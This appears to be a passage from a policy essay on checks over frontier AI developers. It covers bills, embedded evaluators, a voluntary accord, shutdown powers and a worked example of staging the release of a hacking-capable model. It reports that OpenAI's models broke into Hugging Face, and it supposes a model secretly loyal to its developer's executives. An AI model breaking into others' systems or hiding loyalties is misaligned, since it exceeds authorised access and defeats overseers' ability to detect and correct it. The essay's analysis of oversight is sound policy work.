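The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, but somebody also needs to monitor the developer. OpenAI didn't know for roughly a week that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Ten members of the House of Representatives cited this in a September letter, described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They concluded that Congress could not rely on companies' own testing or on "self-selected public reporting" of incidents.

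Two of those members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill would also replace some state safety laws with federal rules, which was unpopular with people who trusted the states more than Congress.

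Democrats won control of both houses in November. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The new version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build other AI systems. These measures could be among the more useful checks on concentrated power, because auditors who examine only the models a company sells would miss any lead it gains from using a model internally.

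Evaluators could also work inside the company. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to such "embedded" evaluators in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Outsiders who see a model during development can raise concerns months before release. But an evaluator whom the company chooses, pays and can dismiss may be slow to criticise it. The arrangement would be more convincing if evaluators could report to a regulator without the company's permission and if the company had to explain any dismissal publicly.

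On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Companies may keep a public promise to avoid embarrassment, but they have the strongest reason to break it when a rival is about to overtake them. The accord also does little to stop a company and the government from misusing a model together.

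### Sharing access and stopping models

Several independent groups with access to a closed model are more likely to find a problem than one. If each has an even chance of noticing that the model is secretly loyal to its developer's executives, a single group will miss this half the time, and three groups will all miss it one time in eight. But the groups have to use different methods, because three groups that all run tests supplied by the company may do no better than one.

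Giving each group its own copy of the weights would make theft more likely. If we assume each copy has a 2% chance of being stolen each year, five copies have nearly a 10% yearly chance of at least one theft. Evaluators can avoid most of this risk by working on the developer's machines, as long as the developer can't cut off their access when they find something embarrassing. A court or legislature could have the authority to restore access.

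Some lawmakers want a stronger check. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. An order could quickly stop a hosted model that was attacking other companies, but not private copies of an open one. Officials could also use the power to punish a company they disliked or to take a service away from its customers. Limiting each order to a short period, and requiring a judge's approval to extend it, would reduce that danger without making the first response too slow.

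### Trading cooperation for open releases

The Manhattan Institute's proposal tries to address power and misuse together. American laboratories would release independently tested models openly on a schedule. In return, they would get protection from competition law so that they could cooperate against threats such as theft.

The schedule matters because companies can't plan around a one-off release. A start-up has more reason to build on American models if it expects a new one every year.

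The institute admits that only a narrow range of models may be suitable, because a model would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and of little help to anyone trying to copy the laboratory's best work. The most competitive model for hacking may well be too dangerous to publish.

The trade could also increase the power it is meant to limit. Companies that meet to discuss theft could agree on prices, or on which customers to refuse, so a regulator would need records of their meetings. Because the companies would publish weaker versions and keep their best models, the trade would help customers more than it would reduce the risk of a coup. Adding audits of how companies use their models internally would address part of that risk.

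### A worked release decision

Tse and colleagues sort open-weight models into three zones. Developers can publish green-zone models, should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and should suspend the release of red-zone models. Z.ai helped write this framework and publishes open models itself, so it has an interest in how the zones are defined.

A model that is excellent at finding and exploiting software flaws but gives little help with biology would probably belong in the yellow zone. In a hypothetical case, anyone who has such a model can find the same 1,000 serious flaws in widely used programs, and a rival will publish an equally good model in six months. Once defenders can use such a model, they need three months on average to repair a flaw on users' machines. If each remaining flaw's chance of being repaired stays constant over time, the share still unrepaired after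 t months is e^(−t/3). The developer's selected partners maintain the programs that contain 800 of the flaws. The other 200 are in programs whose maintainers the developer hasn't invited.

| Choice | When everyone gets such a model | Flaws unrepaired at that point | Flaws unrepaired after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Today | 1,000 | 135 |
| Three-month window for partners, then release | After 3 months | 494 | 182 |
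| Permanent closure, with access for partners | After 6 months, from the rival | 308 | 308 |
| Permanent closure, with no access for partners | After 6 months, from the rival | 1,000 | 1,000 |

**Misuse.** Attackers can use each remaining flaw for three months on average after they get the model. A "flaw-month" is one flaw open to attack for one month. Full release causes 3,000 flaw-months, the three-month window about 1,480, and permanent closure with partners about 925. Permanent closure without partners only delays the 3,000 flaw-months by six months, because nobody repairs any flaws in that time.

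**Defence.** Full release leaves the fewest flaws after six months because all the maintainers can start at once, but attackers use the same model against them while they work. Permanent closure leaves the 200 neglected flaws unfixed until the rival publishes. Under either restricted option, the developer could get more flaws fixed by scanning the neglected programs itself and sending the results to their maintainers.

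Under full release, nobody has exclusive use of the model, although people with more chips can do more with it. The developer and its partners have exclusive use for three months under the window and six months under closure. A government that obtained access in that time could break into foreign networks and stay there after everyone else caught up.

Full release is hard to justify here because a short delay halves the exposure to attack. The choice between three months and six is less clear. The longer delay prevents about 560 flaw-months, so it is the better choice if hacking is the only concern, but someone who also worries about power, or about the maintainers left out, could reasonably prefer three months.

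A sensible compromise is for the developer to announce a release date three months away and let an independent evaluator extend the delay to six. The evaluator should extend it only if records show that partners are still repairing flaws quickly, and should also check how the developer uses the model in the meantime. The developer shouldn't decide whether to extend the delay, because it profits from having the model to itself.

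Different assumptions would change the decision. If the rival published after two months, 611 flaws would remain at that point whether the developer had planned to keep its model closed temporarily or permanently, so a longer delay would achieve nothing. If the partners were responsible for only 400 of the flaws, they would repair 93 more between months three and six, instead of 186. The developer would then do more good by inviting more defenders than by waiting.

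If no rival was likely to catch up for years, keeping the model closed would prevent much more misuse, but it would also preserve the developer's advantage for that long. Audits of how the developer used the model internally would then matter as much as the decision whether to release the weights. If tests couldn't rule out substantial help with creating a pandemic virus, the developer should not publish the model even after a delay of three or six months, because fixing software would not protect people from the virus.
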